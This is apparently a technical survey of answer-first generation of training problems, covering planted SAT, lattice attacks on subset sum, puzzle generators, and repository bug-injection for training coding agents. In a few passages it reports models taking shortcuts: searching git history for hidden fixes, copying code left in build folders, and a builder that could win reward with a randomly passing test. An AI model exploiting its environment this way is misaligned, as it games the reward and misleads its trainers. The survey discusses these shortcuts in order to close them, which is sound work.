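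An assignment that is seventy percent correct is a strong hint. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, measured how much it helps zChaff, a complete solver that sets variables one at a time and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. They used formulas with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and 20 to 60 clauses per variable. zChaff needed between 100 and 100,000 times fewer branchings on the planted formulas than on random formulas of the same size, which are unsolvable at these densities. The two kinds were about equally hard for Satz, another complete solver, which doesn't use the hint because it always tries "false" first, regardless of the literal counts.

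The leak also makes planting favor formulas with many solutions, and those solutions tend to cluster around $A$. A formula with a thousand solutions can arise from a thousand different choices of $A$, so it is a thousand times as likely to appear as a formula of the same size with only one.

### Three repairs, two of them the same

Abadi and colleagues considered an obvious fix, requiring every clause to have at least one false literal as well as at least one true one. That leaves six patterns of true and false literals, and each literal is true in three of them, so the majority vote gives no information about the hidden solution.

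Pairs of literals still reveal the assignment. In four of the six patterns, the first two literals have opposite truth values, so two variables that often appear together unnegated probably have opposite values in $A$. Counting such pairs recovers $A$ once there are about $n^2 \ln n$ clauses. Leaving out constant factors, that is 6.9 million clauses for 1,000 variables, compared with the 6,900 that the majority vote needed before the repair.

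Achlioptas, Jia and Moore reached the same formulas by planting an assignment and its exact opposite, hoping that the pull of one would cancel the pull of the other. A clause that both satisfy must contain a true literal and a false one, which is the same rule. In their tests, these formulas were almost as hard for zChaff as random unsolvable ones. On formulas with 10,000 variables, WalkSAT took as long as it did on random formulas below the threshold, and near 4.2 clauses per variable it could not solve them even in 100 million steps.

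The two pulls cancel only while the search is halfway between the solutions. When WalkSAT started from an assignment that agreed with one of them on 75 percent of the variables, the problem was about as easy as with simple planting. An ordinary search can drift toward one solution by chance, and once a few variables agree with it, the clauses push neighboring variables the same way.

Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, went back to a single planted assignment and changed how often each kind of clause appears. A clause with $t$ true literals under $A$ gets a weight of $q^t$, where $q$ is less than 1, so clauses that $A$ satisfies several times over become rarer. Three patterns have one true literal, three have two, and one has three. The weighted number of true literals is

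$$3q\cdot 1+3q^2\cdot 2+q^3\cdot 3 = 3q+6q^2+3q^3,$$

and the weighted number of false literals is

$$3q\cdot 2+3q^2\cdot 1 = 6q+3q^2.$$

Setting these equal and dividing by $3q$ gives $q^2+q-1=0$, so $q=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx 0.618$. At this value, a literal is equally likely to agree or disagree with $A$, and there is no second solution for a search to drift toward. If $q$ is smaller, most literals disagree with $A$, and Jia and colleagues call the formulas deceptive.

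They also tested Survey Propagation, a program that passes estimates back and forth between clauses and variables. The table gives the highest number of clauses per variable at which Survey Propagation still solved formulas with 10,000 variables. The last column shows how WalkSAT's running time at 5.5 clauses per variable grew with the number of variables.

| Construction | Literals agreeing with $A$ | Survey Propagation succeeds up to | Growth of WalkSAT's time |
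|---|---|---|---|
| Random clauses, nothing planted | none planted | 4.25 | no solution to find |
| Simple planting | 57% | 5.6 | polynomial |
| Assignment and its opposite | 50% | 4.8 | polynomial |
| Weighted, $q=0.618$ | 50% | 4.25 | exponential |
| Weighted, $q=0.3$ | 42% | somewhat above 4.25 | exponential, and steeper |

With $q=0.618$, Survey Propagation failed at the same density as on random formulas, and the two kinds were also about equally hard for zChaff. The deceptive formulas were harder for WalkSAT. With $q=0.4$ and more than about five clauses per variable, it typically failed to solve formulas with only 200 variables within 100 million steps.

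For training, though, the deceptive formulas may be a poor choice. At $q=0.3$, the share of literals that agree with $A$ is slightly further from half than under simple planting. Setting each variable to its less common sign would therefore give a slightly better guess at $A$ than majority vote gives under simple planting. WalkSAT can't learn this rule, but a model trained on thousands of such formulas might.

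### How many literals show the planting

Even at $q=0.618$, pairs of literals give some information about the hidden solution. Two literals in the same clause have opposite truth values about 62 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the assignment-and-opposite method and 50 percent if nothing is planted.

Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013) turned this into a general measure in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*. Their "distribution complexity" $r$ is the smallest number of literals in a clause whose truth values under $A$, examined together, show any bias. Simple planting has $r=1$, and the repairs at 50 percent have $r=2$. For $r$ of 2 or more, the best general methods recover the planted assignment from about $n^{r/2}$ clauses, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 variables, that is about 10,000 clauses when $r=2$ and a million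 when $r=3$.

A builder can hide the solution better with longer clauses. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, each clause has four literals, and the builder makes 37.5 percent of clauses with one true literal, 37.5 percent with two, 12.5 percent with three and 12.5 percent with four. Half of all literals are then true, and any two literals in a clause agree exactly half the time. The bias first appears in groups of three, which contain an odd number of true literals in five cases out of eight, so $r=3$. With $k$ literals per clause, a builder can reach $r=k-1$ this way.

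The planted assignment becomes the only solution at around $n\log n$ clauses, so when $r$ is 3 or more, there is a wide range of densities at which the clauses determine the answer but no known general method finds it efficiently. Feldman and colleagues proved that methods relying only on statistics over the clauses need at least about $n^{r/2}$ clauses to find it.

Raising $r$ all the way to $k$ makes the hidden solution easy to find. With three literals per clause, it requires every clause to have an odd number of true literals. No single literal or pair then shows any bias, but each clause becomes a linear equation in arithmetic where $1+1=0$. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves the whole system quickly. So a planted 3-SAT formula either reveals its solution through bias in single literals or pairs, or can be solved by elimination. Whether any generator can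 resist every efficient solver is tied to whether one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist.

The effect of a bias in pairs depends on the number of clauses. In *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012) used methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous to derive the same balance condition as Jia and colleagues. They concluded that below a certain density of clauses, balanced planted formulas have the same distribution as random ones, so the builder gets, in effect, a typical random formula and one of its solutions. They call this quiet planting.

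Some puzzles need no special weighting. A builder can plant a coloring of a network, where linked points must have different colors, by coloring the points at random and then drawing random links between points of different colors. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) shows that this method is quiet. A link has no equivalent of a negation sign, so it can't favor one color over another.

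Giving each variable more possible values can also hide a planted solution. In a family of puzzles called model RB, the number of possible values grows with the number of variables, and each constraint is a long random list of permitted combinations. The builder only has to make sure each list includes the planted combination. Zhou (2021) proved in *Hiding solutions in model RB* that below the threshold where solutions disappear, planting one or two solutions barely changes the expected number of solutions in large puzzles. Zhou concludes that the planted puzzles are as hard as unplanted ones.

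### Subset sums and lattices

The best-known attack on planted subset-sum problems is geometric, whereas the leaks in 3-SAT are statistical. The builder draws $n$ random whole numbers between 1 and a limit $B$, picks a random subset, and publishes all the numbers and the subset's total. The solver has to find a subset with that total. For example, given 4127, 6553, 2891 and 7306, the builder might pick 4127, 2891 and 7306 and publish their total, 14,324, with the four numbers.

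Abadi and colleagues point out that when $B$ is large enough, a method due to Lagarias and Odlyzko solves almost every instance. A builder therefore can't rely on raising $B$ to make the problem harder, even though there are $2^n$ subsets to try and longer numbers make the arithmetic look harder.

The method turns each number into a vector that also records its position in the list, and does the same for the total:

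$$(1,0,0,0,4127),\quad (0,1,0,0,6553),\quad (0,0,1,0,2891),\quad (0,0,0,1,7306),\quad (0,0,0,0,14324).$$

The sums and differences of these vectors form a lattice, a regular grid of points. Adding the first, third and fourth vectors and subtracting the last gives $(1,0,1,1,0)$, which encodes the planted subset. This vector is very short. Other combinations also end in 0, but when the original numbers have many digits, these combinations usually need large multiples, which make the vectors long. The LLL algorithm, a standard procedure for finding short vectors in a lattice, can then pick out the planted one. Raising $B$ makes the planted vector stand out more, so past a certain point, a higher difficulty setting makes the puzzle easier.

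Planting also gives less information when the task is to find the best answer rather than any valid one. The blog post on testing solvers gives the example of filling a knapsack with as much weight as it can hold. The builder chooses some items that fit and then adds others to the list, so the builder knows that the chosen load is possible but not whether it is the heaviest. A checker can reject anything lighter than the planted load, but it may accept an answer that is not the best.

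### Latin squares with holes

A builder can also start from a finished grid and erase part of it. In *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000) wanted solvable puzzles with adjustable difficulty. Cryptographic problems rewritten as logical formulas are solvable and very hard, but the best solvers could do little more than try every possibility, and the difficulty could not be finely adjusted. As training problems, they are sound but not learnable.

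One generator makes puzzles from Latin squares, which are $n$ by $n$ grids of $n$ colors with each color once in every row and column. It starts from any valid square and makes a long series of random changes, each producing another valid square, until the result is close to uniformly random. It then erases a chosen fraction of the cells at random. The solver fills in the erased cells, and the checker only has to confirm that every row and column contains each color once and that the remaining colors were not changed.

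The puzzle is easy with few holes because most cells have only one possible color, and easy with many holes because there are many solutions. The hardest puzzles are in between. In tests on squares of order 28, difficulty peaked when about a third of the cells were empty. This peak coincides with a sudden drop in the backbone, the share of variables that have the same value in every solution. As holes are added, the backbone falls from nearly all the variables to almost none.

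For a given pattern of holes, a puzzle with two solutions can come from two different complete squares, so it appears twice as often as a puzzle with one. Achlioptas and colleagues had described these puzzles as uniformly distributed, and *Balance and Filtering in Structured Satisfiable Problems*, by Kautz, Ruan and colleagues, corrected this a year later. Planted 3-SAT has the same bias toward problems with many solutions.

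Hiding a solution also made the puzzles easier. Kautz and colleagues compared them with puzzles built forward, by coloring cells one at a time while avoiding obvious conflicts and then using a complete solver to discard the unsolvable ones. They also tried a balanced version of the original generator that makes the same number of holes in every row and column. The table gives the median effort at each method's hardest setting, for squares of order 33.

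| Construction | WalkSAT steps | Satz backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-first, random holes | 4 million | 41 |
| Forward, unsolvable puzzles discarded | 100 million | 394 |
| Answer-first, balanced holes | 600 million | 4,984 |

With random holes, some rows have only one or two gaps, which a solver can fill first and use to complete other rows. Balancing removes these easy starting points. It raised the difficulty more than a hundredfold for both solvers and, unlike the forward method, doesn't require the builder to solve anything.

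The position of the holes matters as well as their number. If they fill whole columns, an efficient procedure can complete the square one column at a time. Kautz and colleagues put all the holes in a band along the diagonal, then shuffled the rows and columns 1,000 times to disguise it. Satz has no code for detecting bands, but it solved every puzzle of this kind with at most one backtrack.

### Testing for a single solution

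People usually expect a Sudoku or a logic puzzle to have exactly one solution, but starting from a finished grid doesn't guarantee this. In a nonogram, for example, the solver reconstructs a picture from the lengths of the runs of black cells in each row and column. If the picture is a 2 by 2 grid with the top-left and bottom-right cells black, every row and column has the clue "1". The picture with the other two cells black gives the same clues, so the puzzle has two solutions.

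The mistake is easy to make with larger puzzles too. *SymStep* (2026) introduces 14 logic grid puzzles, in which clues determine who owns what. A program that checked for uniqueness found that two of the puzzles originally included had two valid solutions each.

To make a Sudoku puzzle, a builder fills in a complete grid, then removes digits as long as the solution stays unique. *BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning tests for language models, first fills the boxes along the diagonal at random, which is safe because they share no rows or columns. It then completes the grid by trial and backtracking before removing cells. After a removal, the builder usually tests uniqueness by running a complete solver to search for a solution that differs from the known one. If the solver finds one, the builder puts the digit back. For logic grids, the builder instead adds true clues until no second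 solution remains.

An ordinary Sudoku needs at most 81 of these tests, and a computer can run each one quickly. The tests are harder for larger puzzles, because proving that there is no second solution means ruling out every alternative. WalkSAT can't do this at all. Achlioptas and colleagues found it "prohibitively expensive" to compute the full backbone of their Latin squares and used an estimate instead. A uniqueness test doesn't need to find the full backbone, but confirming that a solution is unique still requires an exhaustive search. The builder then has to do at least as much work as a solver, which planting was supposed to avoid.

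The builder needs to test for a unique solution only if the checker compares the solver's grid with a stored one. Such a checker would reject any other valid solution, so a puzzle with more than one is unsound. A checker that tests the rules directly accepts any valid grid. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a Sudoku checker of this kind, which confirms that the grid is valid and keeps the given digits. The puzzles in that study also have unique solutions, so both kinds of checker would give the same verdicts.

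Keeping only puzzles with a single solution removes the bias toward puzzles with many solutions, because each puzzle can then come from only one complete grid. But it also limits how hard the puzzles can be. The backbone, which is the share of empty cells that have the same value in every solution, is 100 percent when there is only one solution. Latin squares with random holes are hardest at the point where the backbone is shrinking, so requiring a single solution keeps these puzzles mostly on the easier side of the difficulty peak.

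### Puzzle generators for training language models

*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) trains language models by reinforcement learning on seven types of generated puzzle, including Sudoku, nonograms and logic grids. It checks that each puzzle is logically consistent and has a unique solution, and it controls the difficulty so that training can move from simple puzzles to complex ones. The nonograms are answer-first because each starts from a chosen picture. For the logic grids, the generator fills in clue templates and uses logic solvers to guarantee a single solution. These checks test soundness, but they would not detect a bias like the one in planted 3-SAT, which occurs even though every formula is consistent and the checker is perfect.

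Many recent generators don't plant a solution. The 2026 study with the Sudoku checker also trains models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies. Its generator tries every combination of truth-tellers and liars for the four to six characters and keeps only puzzles with one solution. This is forward construction by brute force, which is adequate for six characters because they have only 64 combinations, whereas 40 characters would have about a trillion.

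*PuzzleClone* (2025) turns an existing puzzle into a program that draws new values at random and calls a logic solver such as Z3 to find the answer. The main risk is that the program misstates the original puzzle, so a second script runs the same encoding with the original values and checks the result against the known answer.

The builder in these systems is a conventional solver that is much better than the language model at this kind of problem, so it can set problems that are hard for the model without starting from the answer. However, it can only use problems it can solve in time. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, generated 1,399 problems from 16 families, including subset sum and the traveling salesman problem, and discarded every instance on which the solver timed out. This removes some of the hardest problems, where planting a solution would be most useful.

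In return, the builder can use the solver to get answers that planting doesn't provide. Sun and Meel aimed for an even split between solvable and unsolvable instances in their yes-or-no problems, and they also included problems about the number of solutions. One is to find how many ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and six. A builder that started with five boxes of each would know that a packing exists, but would still have to count the packings to learn that there are four.

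## Starting from working code

A working program is a ready-made answer. A builder can run it on any input and record the output without knowing how to write the program or even understanding it. Builders commonly turn working programs into training problems in three ways. They can use the recorded outputs as tests for a task described in words, hide one part of a program's run and ask for it, or damage the code and ask for the repair.

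### Tests copied from a program's behavior

Suppose a builder has a program that removes duplicates from a list. The builder writes the problem statement "Write a function that removes the duplicates from a list of numbers", runs the program on a few lists, and stores the outputs as tests. The program happens to sort the list before dropping repeats, so the stored output for [3, 1, 3, 2] is [1, 2, 3].

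A solver might instead keep the first copy of each number in the list. Its function returns [3, 1, 2], which satisfies the statement but fails the test. The test is over-specified because it requires an order that isn't in the statement. In training, it would penalize correct solutions and teach the solver to sort lists when nobody asked it to.

The builder can easily miss this fault, because its own program passes every test by definition. If every test list is already in order, the tests will accept either function, since both turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. To fix the fault, the builder can add "in increasing order" to the statement or have the checker sort the solver's output before comparing.

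A bug in the original program does more damage. Suppose the problem statement asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list, but the program drops a number only when it equals the one just before it. The program returns [3, 1, 3, 2] unchanged, so the test requires a list that still contains a duplicate. A program is always a correct answer to the request "write a function that behaves like this one", but it is a correct answer to the problem statement only if the statement describes its behavior accurately. Running the program can't show whether it does.

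Tests written by people have the same weakness when they accompany one particular solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 repair tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In 35.5 percent of them, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution could do without. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails before any test runs.

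In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the description left out. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three faults in the same function, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

With a few other kinds of fault included, 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had serious flaws. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the share among all 500 tasks is probably lower, though at least 16 percent.

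Over-specified tests also favor a solver that remembers the reference solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task was about.

### Word problems from solution code

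The gap between code and description matters even more when the problem statement is a story. For *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2026), Zhou, Yang and colleagues needed training data for dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions in which each affects the choices available later. Their problems are textbook business cases, such as how much stock to order each month when demand is uncertain. They used GPT-4o to generate 113,000 problems from 91 examples.

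Some of the problems came from forward construction. For the others, the model modifies the code of a known solution and writes a word problem to match. Running the modified code gives the answer, but the word problem has to describe exactly what the code calculates.

In one of their examples, the phrase "end-of-period" changes the problem. A warehouse has an "end-of-period capacity of 3 units", and customers buy one or two units each period. Since at least one unit leaves, the warehouse can start a period with four. If the statement said only "capacity of 3 units", a solver would reasonably limit the starting stock to three and might get a different answer from the one the builder's code gives. Several strong models of the time, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, missed the distinction even with the precise wording.

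To catch mismatches, Zhou and colleagues have a model solve each answer-first problem independently and compare its result with the known answer. If the two disagree, the model gets several rounds to reconsider its reasoning. This recovered 20.8 percent of the examples they would otherwise have discarded. They didn't give the model the answer at the start because it might then invent a plausible derivation for a flawed problem.

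This check loses part of the advantage of starting from the answer, because it discards any problem the model cannot solve after several rounds, whether the statement was wrong or the problem was just hard. The answer-first method mainly adds reliability here, since a builder who starts from the problem has no known answer to compare with.

In the experiments, answer-first problems worked better when only a small number could be generated. Forward problems became more valuable as the dataset grew because they were more varied, even though more of their answers were wrong. The best training set was a mixture of the two, as with integrals and Lyapunov functions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on both kinds outscored GPT-4o on both the easy and the hard parts of a 132-problem test.

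### Hiding one part of a program's run

A builder can avoid the problem of description almost entirely by writing the task in code. A run consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, a program that keeps the first copy of each number turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [3, 1, 2]. The builder can hide any one of the three and ask the solver to find it.

In a programming puzzle, the solver sees a function and has to find an input that makes it return `True`. In one puzzle from *Generating Programming Puzzles to Train Language Models* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022), the solver has to find a whole number `c` such that `c + 50000 == 174653`. A builder who starts from the answer could make this puzzle by choosing 124,653 and adding 50,000.

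Haluptzok and colleagues instead worked forward from puzzles to solutions. They had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, invent puzzles, and a smaller version of Codex then tried to solve each one 128 times. They kept the puzzles for which at least one solution worked when they ran it. The resulting 950,000 pairs of puzzles and verified solutions include no puzzles that the smaller model couldn't solve.

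They then trained GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on these pairs. The share of test puzzles it solved within 100 attempts rose from 7.4 to 38.6 percent. Training on an equal number of pairs with unchecked solutions raised it only to 28.5 percent, so running the code to verify the answers added about 10 percentage points.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, start from the program and input. One model acts as both builder and solver. As the builder, it writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter calculates the output. As the solver, it attempts three kinds of task:

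- **Find the output**, given the program and the input. The solver has to work through the program without running it.
- **Find an input**, given the program and the output. The checker runs the program on the solver's input and accepts any that gives the right output, because several may.
- **Write the program**, given pairs of inputs and outputs. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of pairs, so the builder adds a short description. The solver sees only half the pairs and the checker uses the others too, so a program that just lists the examples it was shown will fail.

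Only the last two tasks require the solver to reverse the builder's calculation. In the first, the solver does the same calculation as the interpreter, and the task is hard because the solver must do it without an interpreter.

A task of this kind can be sound but useless. If a solver has to find an input for which the duplicate remover returns [3, 1, 2], it can answer [3, 1, 2], because the remover doesn't change a list that has no duplicates.

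Before using a task, Zhao and colleagues check that the program runs without errors, returns something, and avoids software packages that could do harm. They also run the program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, since a program that behaves randomly has no fixed answer. Two runs will catch most such programs, but one that returns the result of a coin flip will pass half the time.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model began training with a single example, a program that returns its input. Training raised its average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems collected by people scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code.

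Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) doubt that this approach can go very far. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, they argue that a person who could only interact with a Python interpreter would learn all the intricacies of Python but nothing of the much larger body of knowledge in real software projects. They therefore build problems from those projects.

### Breaking a repository and asking for the repair

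A repository is a folder that holds a software project's code, its tests, and usually a record of every past change. To make a repair problem from a repository, the builder changes the code until some of the tests fail. The original code is the reference answer, and the tests that used to pass are the checker.

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created 50,137 problems from 128 Python projects for a total of about $1,360. They used language models and simple editing programs to break the code, and kept every change that made at least one previously passing test fail. A language model then read the change and one of the failing tests and wrote a bug report to serve as the problem statement.

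In Self-play SWE-RL, a single model again plays both roles and learns from both by reinforcement learning. It is a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. The builder receives a project with everything needed to run it, but no instructions for running its tests, and has to work these out. It then submits five files:

- `bug_inject.diff` contains the changes that break the code.
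- `test_weaken.diff` removes or loosens tests so that the remaining ones no longer fully reveal the bug.
- `test_script.sh` runs the tests.
- `test_files.txt` lists the test files to restore to their original versions before scoring, so that a solver gains nothing by tampering with them.
- `test_parser.py` converts the output of the tests into a list of which ones passed and failed.

The second file also provides the problem statement. Read in reverse, it shows the tests that the builder removed, and the solver is asked to make the code pass them. Because the solver can see the tests, it does not have to guess at unstated details such as the order of a list.

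However, the model could write code that passes those particular tests without repairing the bug. Wei and colleagues did not observe this but recommend keeping some tests hidden in future. They had also tried having the model write bug reports in words, but the reports were often incoherent, they copied from the tests, and they became nearly identical to one another.

### Checking the bug

A program runs seven checks on the five files before the solver sees the problem:

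1. All the listed test files exist in the original project, and they include every file that the weakening step changes.
2. The parser reliably converts the test output into passes and failures.
3. On the original code, the script produces at least a minimum number of passing tests.
4. The bug changes at least a minimum number of code files.
5. At least a minimum number of tests that passed on the original code fail on the broken code.
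6. Weakening the tests makes some of the failing ones pass.
7. Every file changed by the bug contributes to it.

The last check is what Wei and colleagues call inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing puts small errors into correct code to see whether the tests detect them. Inverse mutation testing starts from the broken code, restores one changed file to its correct version, and runs the original tests. If at least one failing test now passes, the file contributes to the bug. The program then breaks that file again and repeats this with the next one.

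Suppose a builder breaks the file that reads dates, then makes a harmless edit to another file to reach the minimum number of changed files. Restoring the second file has no effect on the tests, so the check rejects the bug. The check can also reject a genuine bug when errors in two files each cause the same tests to fail. Restoring either file alone leaves those tests failing, so neither appears to contribute.

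Nobody has to repair the bug to run these checks. The original code passes the tests, so a repair exists.

### Bugs from failed repairs

Many of the bugs in Self-play SWE-RL come from deleting large pieces of code, so the solver mostly has to rewrite what is missing, which real bugs seldom require. To get more variety, Wei and colleagues also use the solver's failed repairs. If an attempt changes the code but some tests still fail, the changed code becomes another problem with the same tests and known answer.

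These "higher-order" bugs contain mistakes that the model made while trying to write correct code, much as human programmers do. The builder gets them without extra work, and they change as the solver improves. Wei and colleagues stop after one round because repairs of failed repairs would be more likely to duplicate existing problems.

### Answers left in the repository

Most projects use a program called Git, which stores every earlier version of the code. After a builder breaks the code, the correct version is one version back, and a solver can display it with a single command. Self-play SWE-RL therefore deletes the history before the solver starts and records the broken code as the first version. It can't delete the history until the builder has finished, because one of the builder's methods is to find old fixes in the history and undo them.

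Models do use this shortcut. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that the official SWE-bench environments still contained later versions of the projects that included the fixes. When the developers trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning in environments with this flaw, the model tended to search for the fixes. The developers measured this by counting commands such as `git log --all`.

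Even after the history is deleted, models may find the missing code elsewhere in the project. *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on several kinds of task, found that models also copied it from a folder of files left over from building the software and from a second copy of the source code. It removed both, along with any installed copies of the project. Each project may contain copies in different places, so builders also need general tests for shortcuts.

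### Rewarding the builder

The builder in Self-play SWE-RL earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeds. Wei and colleagues give it −1 for a bug that fails any check, and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver repairs every time or never. For any solve rate $s$ in between, the reward is

$$1-1.8s.$$

The solver normally makes eight attempts. One success gives the builder a reward of 0.775, four give 0.1, and seven give −0.575. A valid bug whose difficulty makes it useless is penalized less than an invalid one, so the builder can learn to produce valid bugs before it learns to judge how hard they are.

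At $s=1$ the formula would also give −0.8, so the special penalty makes a difference only at zero. There it makes a large one, because the reward falls from 0.775 to −0.8 when the last successful attempt becomes a failure. The builder can't control exactly how many attempts succeed, so it does best to keep some distance from zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected reward is

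$$1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8,$$

which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best target at around 0.2.

They also point out that a clever enough builder could collect this reward without teaching the solver anything. It could add a test that passes at random one time in five, whatever the solver does. Requiring tests to give the same result every time would not prevent this, because a test could base its "random" choice on the text of the solver's code, which differs between attempts. Even without such a trick, a builder might settle on one kind of bug and keep making it more obscure, so that the solver practices only that kind.

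They advise basing the problems on a wide range of real projects and stopping training before the builder drifts far from its instructions. Self-play needs such limits here but not in chess, where the only goal is to get better at winning.

### What improved the solver

Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. Throughout training, the model scored higher than a comparison model that started from the same point and used the same projects, but trained on problems with descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The evaluation tasks were described in words, which the self-play problems never were, so some of what the solver learned carried over to problems stated in a different way.

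Training the model only to create bugs made it worse at repairing them. Training it only to repair a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play runs worked less well than training it to do both. Wei and colleagues think that creating a bug is useful practice in itself, because the builder has to find the tests, understand what they cover, and break something that matters. The fixed collection also could not adapt as the solver improved.

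The builder's instructions also affected how much the solver learned. When told only to introduce bugs, the builder tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`, and the solver learned the least from these. Telling the builder to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and a mixture of removing code and undoing past changes worked best.

The reward formula, by contrast, made little difference. A builder that earned +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any other did almost as well. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single number based on eight attempts is too noisy for the builder to learn what makes a bug hard. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because comparisons on SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about 2 points. Still, most of the value seems to have come from the projects, the checks and the instructions.

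### How closely built bugs resemble real ones

A solver trained on artificial bugs is useful only if it can repair real ones. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of breaking code by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs of each kind, then testing it on SWE-bench Verified. Training on bugs that a language model had introduced on purpose gave the lowest score, 5.7 percent. Automatic edits, such as deleting a loop or changing an operator, gave 8.6 percent. Having a model rewrite a function from its description, and keeping the versions that failed, gave 8.8 percent, and undoing past changes to the project gave 9.2 percent. The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so only the score for the model's deliberate bugs is clearly different from the others.

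In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) offer the explanation that real bugs are usually accidents. In their method, FeatAdd, they ask an agent to add a new feature to a project and keep the result if it breaks an existing test. They compared these accidental bugs with bugs from SWE-smith, with bugs made by undoing changes that people had written (R2E-Gym), and with bugs that the same agent introduced on purpose (BugInstruct).

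The table gives the average size of the change that introduced each kind of bug and the share that Claude Sonnet 4 repaired. The last column gives the SWE-bench Verified score of a 32-billion-parameter model after extra training on about 1,200 successful repairs of each kind. The model scored 49.9 before this training.

| Source of bugs | Files changed | Net lines added | Repaired by Claude | Score after training |
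|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.2 | 6 | 67% | not used |
| R2E-Gym | 2.6 | 36 | 64% | 50.7 |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | −3 | 66% | 50.5 |
| BugInstruct | 1.3 | 12 | 55% | 49.9 |
| FeatAdd | 4.2 | 416 | 41% | 51.9 |

The FeatAdd bugs are the most realistic in type but the least realistic in size. When Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort the bugs by type, the mixture from FeatAdd was close to that of real bugs. SWE-smith had too many errors in logic and conditions. BugInstruct produced mostly errors in stored state and in shared or copied data, but its prompt had suggested bugs of these kinds. The SWE-smith bugs are much closer to real ones in size, because each FeatAdd change includes a whole new feature. The known answer to a FeatAdd problem is the project as it was before the feature was added, so a solver could pass the tests by deleting the feature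 instead of fixing it.

The benefit for training was modest. FeatAdd bugs raised the score by 2 points, compared with less than 1 point for the best alternative.

In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reversed 13,407 real bug fixes from 688 projects and trained a 9-billion-parameter model to turn the correct code back into the broken code. The model can then introduce similar bugs into other projects. One version writes the broken code itself, and another describes the change in words for a second model to carry out. The second model receives only ordinary editing instructions and is not told that the result is meant to be a bug.

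Three software engineers compared these bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified and judged which they would be more likely to meet in practice. They chose the artificial bug 55.9 percent of the time for the first version and 61.2 percent for the second. They chose bugs from the best version of SWE-smith's rewriting method 51.8 percent of the time, and bugs from deliberate edits much less often. A bug can't be more realistic than a real one, so scores well above 50 percent probably reflect what engineers expect a bug to look like.

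The trained model also produces duplicate bugs less often. When Chen and colleagues generated 200 bugs for each of 50 files, 88 percent of the trained model's usable bugs were distinct, compared with 62 percent for a general-purpose model prompted to introduce bugs.

The new bugs also appear to be much harder than real ones. Four models from 2026 repaired 70 to 97 percent of the real bugs, but only 17 to 37 percent of those from the second version. Memorization may explain part of the gap, since OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the SWE-bench Verified fixes word for word. Incomplete bug reports may explain another part. A language model writes each report from the code change and a failing test. The automatic checks confirm that the bug breaks a test, but not that the report contains enough information for a solver to know what the test requires.

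## Starting from a known fact or a reached end state

Developers want agents to learn many tasks that involve no formulas or code, such as finding an obscure fact on the web or updating records using several office programs. A builder can still start from the answer, which may be a fact it has read or a state it has already reached on a computer.

### Inverting a search question

In 2025 OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that test how well agents find information on the web. *LakeQA* (2026) describes how people wrote them. Each writer started from a fact and added clues until only that fact seemed to fit. The writer then ran up to five simple searches to check that none revealed the answer, and confirmed that existing models failed to answer the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder.

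Suppose a builder starts from an invented bridge, the Larkin Bridge, and asks, "Which bridge opened in 1931, was designed by a former clockmaker, closed after a flood in 1954, and appears on a beer label?" Anyone who has the name can check the four clues in a few minutes, but a solver without it has to find candidates and check them one at a time, because nobody keeps a list of bridges by their designers' first trades.

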